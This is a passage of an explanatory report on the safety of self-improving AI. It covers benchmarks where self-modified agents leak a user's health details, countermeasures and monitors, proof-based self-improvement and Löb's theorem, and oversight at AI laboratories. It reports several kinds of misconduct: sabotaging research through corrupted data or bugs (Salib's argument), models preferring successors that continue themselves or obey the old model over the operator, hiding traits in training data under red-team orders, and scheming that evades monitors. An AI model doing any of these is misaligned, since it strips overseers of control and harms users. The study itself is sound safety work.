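A habit can turn harmful without an attacker. In the SEABench benchmark, agents assist a fictional user named Alice, whose email, calendar, bank and health records fill 89 files. Each of the 48 task sequences starts with ordinary jobs and ends with safety tests, and the agent may rewrite part of its harness only during the ordinary jobs. It can change its standing instructions in 16 of the sequences, its memory in another 16, and its tools in the remaining 16. For comparison, an otherwise identical agent that never modifies itself takes the same tests. Das and colleagues ran the benchmark on Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

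In one case, an agent carried a habit from family logistics into a message to a friend. Complete information is useful for family logistics, such as planning a trip with Alice's father. The agent, running on Grok 4.3, wrote itself a rule to disclose information fully whenever a request involved family coordination, and to treat health, financial and insurance details as shareable. Alice later asked it to write to her friend Bob about dinner, because a morning commitment might make her late, and to use the same style as for family logistics. Bob only needed to know that she might be late, but the agent told him that she had a well-woman exam at 10:30 and named her doctor and clinic.

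Alice's request partly invited this, since it also asked for the full context from her appointment details. In another test, she goes further and asks the agent to send Bob her insurance and bank details. That test partly measures whether an agent will overrule its user, which is a different question from whether it has picked up a bad habit.

Das and colleagues compared self-modified agents with unchanged ones on 720 final tests. Their software had rewritten each test up to five times to find a version on which the modified agent failed and the unchanged agent stayed safe. Self-modification raised task completion from 35.7% to 47.2%, but the modified agents failed on safety in 316 tests (43.9%). The unchanged agents had no safety failures because of how the tests were chosen. The 43.9% rate shows that such failures exist and can be found, but it is weak evidence of how often they would occur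 in everyday use.

A fairer comparison includes all the versions of the tests that the search tried. In 3,435 attempts each, the modified agents failed 1,105 times and the unchanged agents 833 times, so *J* fell from 75.7% to 67.8%. The search was steering towards failures by the modified agents, so these are not everyday rates either, but the count does include failures by the unchanged agents. In 514 attempts only the modified agent failed, and in 242 only the unchanged one did, so self-modification prevented about one failure for every two it added.

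Modified agents failed 55.8% of the final tests when they could change their tools, 38.8% when they could change their standing instructions, and 37.1% when they could change their memory. One agent built a tool for planning hikes that hid booking references only if the caller turned on that option.

### What the countermeasures cost

Researchers have tried several ways of keeping or restoring safety.

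| Countermeasure | Effect | Cost in capability |
|---|---|---|
| A short round of safety training after self-training | Safe responses rose from 59.5% to 62.75% | Not reported |
| Telling the agent to treat memories only as references | Refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9% | None on 50 coding tasks |
| Storing refusals in memory | Prevented much of the rise in harm | Fewer harmless tasks completed |
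| Checking skills when the agent saves and reuses them | Harm in new tasks fell from 21.3% to 4.0% | 12.7 points of task completion |
| A gentler version of the same checks | Harm fell to 5.3% | 1.3 points |
| Limiting drift from the starting answers | No comparison without the limit | Not measured |
| Reading the agent's reasoning | Stopped 70.9% of harmful outputs | Blocked 9.7% of safe outputs |

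Safety training has had mixed results as a remedy. After Shao and colleagues' short version, with 1,000 pairs of examples, the model was still less safe than it had been before self-training. *Self-Jailbreaking* reports that a small amount of training in reasoning about safety largely fixed the problem and preserved reasoning ability. Heavier safety training can make a model refuse too much. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), two safety-training methods raised a 7-billion-weight model's refusals of harmless prompts from 1.6% to 36.4% and 41.2%. The model still didn't reliably refuse when it had to infer the harmful aim from scattered pieces. A self-improving system might need safety training after every round, so even small drawbacks could add up.

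Storing refusals in memory has a similar drawback. When Zhao and colleagues let agents keep notes from harmful tasks they had refused, the agents carried out fewer harmful tasks but became too ready to refuse, and so completed fewer harmless ones. Before this change, their notes had made them too ready to act.

The skill checks come from Mao and colleagues, whose system uses one model to mark unsafe passages in each new skill and another to delete them. It also retires skills that have led to harm. The deletions sometimes remove steps that later tasks need, which is probably why completion fell so much. The gentler version replaces a skill only after the repaired copy passes a trial on harmless tasks.

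Other results from the same experiment suggest that safety needn't reduce task completion this much. When Mao and colleagues ran their controls using only information about usefulness, harm fell to 8.0% and task completion rose from 53.3% to 72.0%. With an existing rule-based security add-on called SecureClaw, harm fell to 4.7% and completion rose to 60.0%. Each figure is based on 150 tasks, so the difference between 4.0% and 4.7% is a single task. Clearing out bad skills and blocking obviously dangerous actions provided much of the safety gain without making the agent less useful.

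Tools from the internet need checking too. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn them into tools. The best model refused 7.3% of the time, and 69.0% when told to assess safety first. Every project in the test was infected, so the result doesn't show how many clean projects an agent would reject under the same instruction.

Checks like these look for particular dangers. A limit on drift is meant to catch any large change, including kinds that nobody thought to test for. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, measure how far a model's answers have moved from its first ones with a weighted sum:

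drift = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary

"Distribution" is the change in the overall spread of answers, and "structure" covers length and layout. The process stops if drift passes 0.44, an answer breaks all its constraints, the risk of losing earlier gains gets too high, or quality stops changing.

Sahoo and colleagues tried this on 189 tasks, having an 8-billion-parameter model revise its own answers. Average quality rose from 0.672 to 0.795 in coding and from 0.689 to 0.805 in mathematics, and the model broke no constraints in either area. In truthfulness, average quality rose only from 0.678 to 0.704, and there were 170 violations, over half of them fabrications. Average drift stayed below the limit in all three areas. But there was no run without safeguards, so we can't tell whether the safeguards prevented anything or limited the model's improvement.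 The paper also gives the share of tasks that settled as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another.

This method has deeper problems when used for self-improving agents. The model in the experiment revised its answers, while its weights and harness stayed the same. The index also measures the size of a change, which may have little to do with how dangerous it is. A new layout can add up to 0.21 to the drift without making an answer any less safe, whereas the fault in the hiking tool was only one default setting. Sahoo and colleagues point out that the index can't reveal a problem that was there from the start.

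Das and colleagues used a monitor to read the agent's reasoning before releasing its output. In reasoning from Kimi K2.5, risks that the agent raised but did not resolve rose from 27.8% of the total before self-modification to 46.6% after. The monitor stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly blocked 11 of 113 safe ones.

How much those false alarms matter depends on how common harmful outputs are. Suppose that 100 of an agent's next 10,000 outputs are harmful. At the same rates, the monitor would stop about 71 of them and block about 964 safe outputs, so only 7% of its alarms would be right. Someone would have to review every blocked output, or the agent would lose nearly a tenth of its useful work.

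The monitor stopped about 90% of the harmful outputs that came from changed instructions or memory, but only 54.8% of those that came from changed tools, because deciding to use a tool like the hiking planner looks innocent. Outsiders often can't read a commercial model's full reasoning, and reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide even for the laboratories that can read it.

### From test agents to frontier systems

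The exact percentages from these experiments probably don't apply to the best models of late 2026, which are much more capable than the models tested. The evidence on weights comes from open models with 7 to 70 billion weights, and all of Mao and colleagues' agents ran on one mid-range model, MiniMax-M2.7. A frontier laboratory can also mix safety training into every stage, whereas most of these researchers tested self-improvement methods without it.

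But greater ability doesn't seem to remove the problem. Shao and colleagues gave seven models records of past cases in which an unhelpful action had earned the best ratings. In one run of 40 new cases, GPT-5 acted against the interests of the user or the company 14 times and Gemini 2.5 Pro 39 times. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a person with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. Without the records, no model acted against those interests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both leading models in 2025, so the gap between them probably comes more from how their developers trained them than from ability.

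Better safety training may reduce harmful behaviour without preventing it from increasing when a model has notes in memory. In Zhao and colleagues' browser tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out far fewer harmful tasks than GPT-4o, but with notes in memory both figures rose by about 35% relative to their starting values. However, telling models to assess safety before adopting outside code worked much better on those that were good at analysing code, so frontier systems may be easier to protect if their developers know what to warn them about.

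The largest gap in the evidence concerns recursive self-improvement (RSI) itself. Pu and colleagues find that studies of systems whose improver has been revised mainly measure gains in ability, and seldom test whether the same system stayed safe and people could still intervene. A careless habit can do more harm in an improver than in an ordinary agent because it can enter every version the improver produces. Developers could check for this by running safety tests on each version they keep. As with tests of ability, they would need to set aside some safety tests that they don't use to choose which versions to keep.

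## Whether a system would build the successor its developers asked for

Safety tests can only sample a successor's behavior, while a proof would cover every case. The strongest guarantee anyone has proposed for a self-improving system depends on such a proof.

### Rewriting only after a proof

The Gödel machine, which may rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite will help, can change even the part that approves rewrites. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, expressed its goal as a formula, typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

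*u* = E[*r*(now) + *r*(now + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)]

Here *r* is the reward at each step, *T* is the last step, and E is the average over the ways the environment might respond.

The machine starts with one program that does the ordinary work, perhaps badly, and another that searches for proofs. The search begins from axioms describing the hardware, the starting code, the rewards and costs, and whatever the designers know about the environment. It produces candidate replacements for the current code and tries to prove that switching to a given candidate now gives a higher *u* than leaving the code alone. When the search completes such a proof, the machine switches to that candidate.

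If the machine leaves its code alone, it continues searching and might find a better rewrite later. The proof therefore has to show that switching now is better than waiting, which is why Schmidhuber calls an accepted rewrite globally optimal, given the axioms and the available resources. The rule also protects the machine's goal, because the machine evaluates every replacement by its present formula. A replacement with a different goal could pass only if it would still score higher by that formula.

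The guarantee covers only what the formula and the axioms express. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, an axiom adds 3 to the total reward whenever two particular input bits are both 1. A system that tampered with the source of those bits would satisfy the formula just as well as one that did the intended work, and the proof would be equally valid.

Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove, and that for some goals and environments it will never prove one. He replies that where no proof exists, people can't do much either. This is unconvincing, because people improve software all the time by trying things out, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does instead of using proofs.

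### Why a neural network resists proof

The arithmetic in a neural network is exact, so anyone can find out what it outputs for a given prompt by running it. A proof that new weights are better would also have to cover the prompts nobody has run. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, too many to check one at a time.

Programmers can avoid this problem in proofs about ordinary programs by using the program's structure. For example, they can prove that a sorting routine works on lists of any length because each step does a definite job that the proof can refer to. Training a network doesn't produce a similar description of what each part does. Researchers can prove narrow facts about small networks, such as that a slight change to an image will not change its label, but they have no formal statement of "better at research" or "still does what its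 developers intend". They would also need axioms about the people and computers the system will deal with.

Schmidhuber has since co-written a paper that replaces the proof with an estimate. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026), Wang, Piękos and colleagues point out that a coding agent's benchmark score can be a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. They use the biological idea of a clade, an ancestor and all its descendants, to judge which agents are worth modifying further. This seems a sensible way to choose among agents, but it gives evidence about a line of successors only after someone has built part of it.

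### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Even if these practical difficulties disappeared and a system could prove anything about its successor that logic allows, it would still have a problem, because the successor would act on proofs of its own.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve the construction of other agents much like themselves, goals included. They call these tiling agents because the pattern repeats. Take a parent that acts only after proving that an action is safe, and suppose it is considering a faster child with the same rule and the same axioms. By reading the child's code, the parent can establish that

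if the child takes an action, the child has proved the action safe.

Before building the child, the parent needs to know that

if the child takes an action, the action is safe.

The missing link is the principle that whatever these axioms prove is true. It looks harmless, since the parent relies on the same axioms itself. But the mathematician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that no consistent system can have this principle in general. Let *T* be a formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and write □*P* for "*T* proves *P*". Löb's theorem is that

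if *T* proves (□*P* → *P*), then *T* proves *P*.

*T* can therefore prove "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true" only if it can already prove *P*. If *T* could prove this for every statement, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

Suppose *T* proves □*P* → *P*. Logicians can build a sentence *L* that is equivalent to "if *T* proves *L*, then *P*".

1. If *T* proves *L*, it can also prove that it has done so, and *L* then yields *P*. *T* can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □*L* → □*P*.
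2. Combining this with the assumption, *T* proves □*L* → *P*.
3. That statement is equivalent to *L*, so *T* has proved *L*.
4. *T* can check that proof, so it proves □*L*, and step 2 then gives *P*.

The parent could avoid the theorem's limit by working out each of the child's actions in advance and proving it safe. But if the parent can do that, the child is no cleverer than the parent, and there was little point in building it. According to *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), the limit is that a proof system can trust itself only on questions it has already answered.

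### Partial solutions

The simplest workaround is to give the child weaker axioms. A stronger system can prove a weaker one sound, so a parent with ten levels of strength can approve a child with nine. After ten generations, no levels are left. Starting from an infinitely high level doesn't help, because any descending sequence of these levels ends after finitely many steps. Each child can also prove less than its parent, even though the goal is self-improvement.

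Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found ways to stop the decline, but these had strange side effects. In one, each system trusts the next on a condition that it can confirm for any particular number but cannot prove for all numbers at once. Every generation then keeps at least the strength of a common base theory, but an agent built on ordinary arithmetic may end up believing that standard set theory contains a contradiction. Another solution adds an unknown number *k* to the axioms and uses up one unit of it with each act of trust. Someone outside the system can see that *k* may be as large as we like, but the agent cannot prove that any of it is left. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had shown that tiling was logically possible but had not found beliefs that anyone would want to give a real agent.

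Weaver (2013) changed what trust requires. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* adds a notion of a statement being assertible, which roughly means that there are good grounds for asserting it. A system can verify its own soundness in this weaker sense. The method works best when the second agent only thinks and leaves the acting to the first. Weaver suggests that, for a self-modifying machine, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. This resembles the practical advice to keep the evaluator out of the system's reach, although Weaver arrived at it through logic.

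*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) drops the assumption that an agent always knows whether it knows something. Step 1 above depends on an ability of that kind, and Löb's theorem doesn't follow in the weaker logic. Such an agent resembles a person with good evidence for particular beliefs but no proof that all of them are right. This is more realistic, but it doesn't give the parent the certainty it was looking for.

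### What logical induction changed

*Logical Induction* (2016) describes a procedure that works with probabilities instead of certainty. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, and revises these as proofs come in. The procedure treats the probabilities as market prices and sets them so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk.

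A procedure of this kind can trust its own later beliefs. Call its present probability for a statement *P*now and its later one *P*later. For a statement *φ*, and roughly speaking,

*P*now(*φ*, given that *P*later(*φ*) > 0.95) ≥ 0.95

This holds even if *φ* looks unlikely today. The result is an approximation that improves the longer the procedure runs.

Self-reference still causes trouble, but only in a small region. Let *φ* be the sentence "the later probability of *φ* will be below 0.5". If the later probability is exactly 0.5, *φ* is false, and if it is slightly lower, *φ* is true. A logical inductor assigns *φ* a very low probability given that the later probability is exactly 0.5, but about 0.5 given that it is extremely close to 0.5. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that the self-trust property gives present beliefs access to later ones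 only with limited precision, which is enough to avoid the paradox. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* reaches a similar view about a different kind of reasoner, whose estimates remain open to revision.

Löb's theorem is therefore less of a barrier than it seemed in 2013, if developers will accept a high probability in place of a proof. But the result is about a procedure trusting itself after more thought, and a new model may reason quite differently from the old one. The result also concerns only whether beliefs are accurate, and a successor could have accurate beliefs about everything and still use them for something its developers never asked for.

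*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) returns to agents with goals, which choose whatever action has the highest expected value. It sketches conditions under which such agents keep their properties when they could modify themselves. One condition is that the agent knows what its later self will choose. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* examines what happens when this knowledge is imperfect. An error of size *ε* weakens the guarantee by *ε*, so a self-modification might still look better than none by up to that amount. The errors don't grow in the proof, but the agent has to reduce them towards zero by learning.

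Demski has since moved to a question closer to what AI laboratories do, according to *Abram Demski*, a page from the research training programme MATS. One logical inductor represents human scientific progress and another represents AI progress, and Demski asks when the first should trust the second. None of this work shows whether a company should trust a particular network, but it has made clear that trusting a successor's reasoning and trusting its goals require separate evidence.

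### An AI with its own alignment problem

A system that cannot be sure of its successor might decline to build one. Salib (2024) makes this argument in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, against the common view that any capable goal-seeking system would improve itself. Salib uses words such as "fear" as shorthand for how such a system would act, and the argument does not require an AI to have feelings.

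If an AI that is rewarded for each paper clip it makes copies that reward rule into a stronger successor, the successor is rewarded only for its own clips, and the two compete for metal. The AI might instead tie both of them to a single shared reward. Salib argues that this would still fail because of goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns to pursue something that went along with the reward in training. The first AI may have learned to pursue bending metal. The successor, trained on the same reward, may discover that casting is faster and learn to pursue casting. It would do better on the training reward because it makes more clips, but it would be a rival to the first AI, which still pursues bending.

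Salib gives a real example from a simple game. Researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests. Each chest needed a key, and in training there were always more chests than keys. When they moved the AI to a game with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

An AI could not simply copy its real goal into a successor, because that goal lies somewhere in billions of weights, which the AI can read no better than people can. Salib concludes that alignment is about as hard for an AI as it is for people.

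How the AI responds to this depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger, and aligning a successor. Salib considers all six possible orders and finds it by far the most likely that the AI will recognise the danger first, then become able to improve itself, and learn to align a successor last. The reason is that most people can follow the argument that AI might be dangerous, but only a few can advance the technology, and nobody has solved alignment. In the orders where alignment comes first, an AI would improve itself as fast as it could, but Salib notes that people would probably solve alignment soon too if it were that easy. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off for a while at around human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

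A system can become much more powerful through changes that hardly put its goals at risk, such as running faster. Salib grants that faster hardware is a fairly safe improvement, but argues that a system might have to build a chip factory to get it, which people would notice. He also argues that an enormous speedup might change what the system pursues. But a system can also gain speed without a factory by rewriting software, as Claude Mythos Preview did with a small training program. Proof is also most realistic for such changes, since showing that two programs give the same output requires no definition of "better".

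A system could also run extra copies of itself. Salib warns that copies with self-referential goals would compete, and that large groups can behave in ways none of their members intended. A cautious system could limit both dangers by deleting each copy when its task was done. Cotra's formula implies that extra labour alone can speed up research a good deal, so an AI that only made itself faster and ran more copies might still make a lot of progress before it had to risk building a real successor.

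A system might also verify a successor without solving alignment in general, since it would only need enough evidence about one particular model. It could change one thing at a time, run a vast number of tests and keep the old version. But a successor with different goals would have reason to behave well in the tests and to prevent a return to the old version. Successful verification would not necessarily help people, because the successor would share the original system's goals, whatever those were. A system with a simple goal might also find verification easier than one trying to preserve the whole of human values, in which case caution would delay the best-aligned systems longest.

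The third reply, that developers can order the work, matters most in 2026. Salib's argument applies to a system that decides for itself whether to improve. Today's laboratories tell their models to work on the next models, and the models do it. Progress hasn't levelled off so far. The argument therefore offers little protection under present conditions, though this doesn't refute Salib, who made the prediction conditional and explicitly excluded systems that people use as tools for improving AI.

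If Salib is right about an AI's incentives, ordering an AI to build its successor could make matters worse. Salib suggests that AIs might hold back human research by corrupting data, adding bugs to code or producing misleading results, and regards this as a possible safeguard against superintelligence. The same behavior would sabotage the work of a developer who had asked for a better model. A system with these incentives might also build the successor to suit itself.

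### What a model identifies with

Salib sets aside whether the successor is the same AI or a different one. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested whether this distinction affects a model's choices. They trained five variants of each of five open models. Three of the models had between about 30 and 120 billion weights, and two were smaller, fast versions of larger families. Each variant learned to describe "I" as one of five things: its weights, the process now running, its model family, its goal, or its preferences.

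Each variant was trained on 1,200 short dialogues that described what the model is and when it ends. Another model checked that the dialogues contained no wishes, intentions or value judgments. Even so, the variants became more likely to reject a change that would end whatever they identified with. Rejections rose by 45 percentage points for variants that identified with their weights, 52 for the running process, 27 for the family, 8 for the goal and 24 for the preferences. The variants didn't become more resistant in general, since the average rejection rate for changes to other attributes fell in 14 of 20 cases.

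Hao and Ho then asked the models to imagine building their own successor at the operator's request. The successor was more capable and had no goal, preferences or self-concept yet. The old model could train it to see itself as the old model's continuation, as a separate individual that puts the old model's instructions above the operator's, or as a separate individual that takes its instructions from the operator.

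| What the model identified with | Continuation | Old model's instructions first | Follows the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained models | 4% | 0% | 96% |
| Weights | 11% | 4% | 85% |
| Running process | 10% | 4% | 86% |
| Model family | 48% | 8% | 43% |
| Goal | 44% | 10% | 46% |
| Preferences | 43% | 17% | 41% |

Variants that identified with their exact weights or running process, which a new model cannot share, mostly chose the successor the operator asked for. Those that identified with their model family, goal or preferences, which a successor can share, chose to make it their continuation about half the time, ranging from 29% to 60% depending on the model.

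Hao and Ho's scenario doesn't quite support their description of this as reproduction against the operator's instruction, because the operator asks for a successor and lets the model choose the configuration. A successor that regards itself as a continuation of the old model might also obey the operator. The option in the middle column is more worrying, because putting the old model's instructions first would weaken the operator's control. The untrained models never chose this option, while the preference variants chose it 17% of the time.

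In another scenario, the old model was the only system with its current preferences, and no backup would remain. Even the untrained models passed their own preferences to the successor 98% of the time. Hao and Ho also asked three of the five models to configure the successor of an unrelated system. The trained variants of gpt-oss and Gemma chose much as they had for themselves. Variants of the third model, Muse, that identified with preferences kept the old ones 95% of the time for their own successor and 72% for the unrelated one. Much of the effect may therefore be a general tendency to keep existing settings rather than self-preservation, with some added favouritism in Muse towards its own preferences.

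The models only chose among written options. None had access to a real successor, its own weights or any tools, and Hao and Ho trained each variant only once. The experiment shows that a model's description of itself can change which successor it says it would build, but not that the model would actually build it during months of work among other agents and human reviewers. Even so, the self-descriptions were ordinary, and a company that writes similar statements into its training data could include questions like these in its tests.

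### Traits in model-written data

A model's traits can pass to newer models by accident. Developers train new models partly on text written by older ones, and a new model can pick up an older model's trait from text that doesn't appear to mention that trait. Researchers call this subliminal learning. Filtering out objectionable passages does little to prevent it, because the text may not contain any.

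A model can also hide a trait in training data on purpose. In a stress test reported in October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic told Claude to write data that would pass safety screening but make a small research model misaligned. They let Claude practise against the screen, and with enough attempts it succeeded. Because they ordered the attack, the result isn't evidence that Claude would do this unprompted. But it does mean that developers cannot rely on inspecting the data to find out what a successor will inherit from it.

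### Small losses over many generations

Even small errors compound when each system builds the next. Suppose each generation preserves a share *f* of what remains of the developers' original request. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the share left after *n* generations is *f*ⁿ. At 99% fidelity, about 61% remains after 50 generations (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). For a single requirement, 61% is the chance that it has survived.

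| Fidelity per generation | After 10 generations | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

Fifty generations of full-scale models would take years at the present pace, but harnesses change much faster, as the eight-day run of AIDE² showed.

Nobody has measured *f* for a real system, and errors are unlikely to be independent. A successor that follows developers' instructions less closely may also take less care over the next successor, which would speed up the losses. If the same training flaw damages the same requirement every time, it will do less new damage in later generations, and more than 61% will survive.

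Correcting errors changes the result more than a small gain in fidelity does, but developers have to compare each successor with their original requirements, not just with its parent. Suppose that fidelity is 99% per generation and that a check finds and repairs half of the errors it looks for. If the check compares each model only with its parent, it can find only new errors, and any it misses become part of the standard for the next generation. The loss falls to 0.5% per generation, which leaves 78% after 50 generations and less after that. If the check compares each model with the original requirements, it can also find errors that earlier checks missed, and fidelity to them settles at about 99% however many generations follow. This assumes that a later check may find an error that an earlier one missed. If the checker can't detect a certain kind of error, it will miss that error in every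 generation.

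## Supervising, slowing and stopping the process

Comparing every successor with its developers' original requirements takes reviewers, and at the leading laboratories reviewers are already short of time.

### Approval by people who can't keep up

Anthropic's engineers merge about eight times as much code as they did in 2024. A team that used to spend an hour a day reading changes would now need the whole working day to read them with the same care. Anthropic expects that once AI-written code is as good as human code, people will stop writing code and only review it.

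Work is harder to review for someone who did none of it. One Anthropic employee had gone about five months without writing any code. Another said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are informal remarks, but they describe the loss of understanding that could make approval a formality.

Conitzer describes a bail judge who never overrules the risk score, even though the judge has experience, a familiar setting and a fairly simple program to question. Someone approving a self-improving system's next step would have none of these advantages, and would have to assess a superhuman AI's arguments about an even more capable one. AI already out-argues champion debaters, so a convincing argument for the step would not be evidence that it is safe.

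Approval records don't show whether reviewers are still reading the changes they approve. A reviewer who accepts 99 changes out of 100 may have read them all and found one fault, or may have stopped reading. To tell the difference, developers need to test reviewers on changes with known faults. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar experiment for research papers, in which one team has an agent hide errors and another team, with AI help, tries to find them. The same could be done with code. If reviewers found 12 of 20 planted faults, they would probably miss about two in five real faults of the same kind. They might do much worse on kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant.

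### Models that monitor other models

Automated monitors therefore do much of the checking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a staged system. Simple detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which are slower and use more computing power. The investigators search the model's actions and whatever reasoning they can read for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. The system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

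OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting worrying activity. If a critical security boundary seems to have been crossed, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a sensible default because the work stops if staff are unsure. But an hour can still pass between detection and a pause. If 10,000 agents were running, as in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project, they would do 10,000 hours of work in that time.

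Developers also can't begin to respond until a monitor notices something, which can take much longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. Anthropic found three of them in July by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts, and the fourth case, which happened in January, came to light in August, when staff were collecting material to share with METR.

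Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no other case as serious. People could not have done this review themselves, since at five minutes per transcript it would take one person about 380 working years. The reassuring result therefore depends on Claude's judgment of Claude's behaviour, and it covers only the kind of problem that the first scan was designed to detect.

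### Reading a model's reasoning

OpenAI has relied most on chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose authors include Pachocki and researchers from several rival companies, called the method promising but imperfect because it misses some misbehaviour.

The method depends on developers rewarding only the model's results and never its reasoning, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad intention in its reasoning. If they punished bad thoughts, the model might learn to stop writing them down while still acting on them. Pachocki says that OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users partly to protect that reasoning from this kind of pressure.

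Pachocki now reports that OpenAI can rely on the method less and less. Models mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it, and better pretraining has made them much smarter even when they write no reasoning.

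If a model's private reasoning is no longer separate from its messages, developers might be able to separate them again. Unwritten reasoning is a more fundamental problem, because a monitor can't read it. Self-improvement could unintentionally make this problem worse. A loop that rewards lower running costs would favour a model that gets the same answer with less written reasoning.

Research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its actual motives (Fortune, 2026). Pachocki hopes to combine written reasoning with monitors that read the network's internal activity, as the first stage of OpenAI's new system does. He expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress in general.

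### What outside reviewers found

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has missed. If they did, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The report includes Claude's review of the assessment.

METR staff reviewed this argument in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods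 would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples withheld from the public version.

This matters for self-improvement because limited capability is the only safeguard that successful self-improvement is certain to remove. Unless other safeguards and alignment improve at the same time, the company's case that its models are safe weakens with each better model.

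The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. But in May, when METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on automated research, it had also been reassured by what the model could not yet do. METR said that on the report's evidence alone it would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, that the model couldn't do the research.

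### Having AI do the alignment research

If people can't keep up with AI research, they may not keep up with alignment research either. The laboratories therefore hope to automate much of that work too.

Anthropic tried this with a group of Claude agents. It gave them an open question: can a weaker model reliably supervise a stronger one? People will eventually be the weaker party, so a good answer would be useful. The experiment scored each method by how much of a performance gap it closed:

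share recovered = (method's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the weak supervisor's score on its own, and the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. Suppose the floor is 60% and the ceiling is 80%. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, which in this example would be a score of 64.6%. The agents recovered 97%, which would be a score of 79.4%.

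People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The agents designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. They worked for a total of 800 hours, around ten times the 80 hours that two people would perhaps work in a week. The computing cost about $18,000, or only $22.50 an hour.

The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which are the ones developers need to align. A program could also score each of the agents' attempts against known correct answers, which is often impossible in alignment research.

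Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute base their objection on this difference. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, where experts may disagree about what counts as a good answer. On some fuzzy tasks, human judgment is also systematically wrong, so human approval is a bad training signal. Alignment research has many such tasks.

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps estimate the probability that the next is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. They set aside the possibility that the old agents sabotage the work, and argue that even honest agents could produce a convincing assessment that is badly wrong.

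One reason is that developers can't put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens. They have to test something else, such as its honesty in an artificial setting, and then judge how well the result predicts its behaviour elsewhere. The other is that they have to combine many pieces of evidence that may share the same mistake.

A mistake shared across studies can matter a lot. Suppose a new agent has a 50% chance of being a schemer before any testing, and agents then test it in ten studies. A harmless agent passes every study, while a schemer has a 50% chance of passing each one. If the studies are independent, a schemer passes all ten with probability 1/1,024, so after ten passes the chance that the agent is scheming falls to about 0.1%.

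Now suppose that all ten studies depend on one assumption about how models work, and that there is a 10% chance that the assumption is false and a schemer passes everything. A schemer then passes all ten with probability

0.1 + 0.9 × 1/1,024 ≈ 0.101

and the chance of scheming after ten passes is 0.101/(1 + 0.101), or about 9%. That is more than ninety times the first estimate, although none of the ten studies reported its results wrongly. Ten thousand more studies with the same assumption would hardly reduce it.

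Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect shared assumptions to be a worse problem with AI. Copies of one model have the same weights and training, and they can produce far more papers than anyone can read. Training on human approval removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the rest. AI may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

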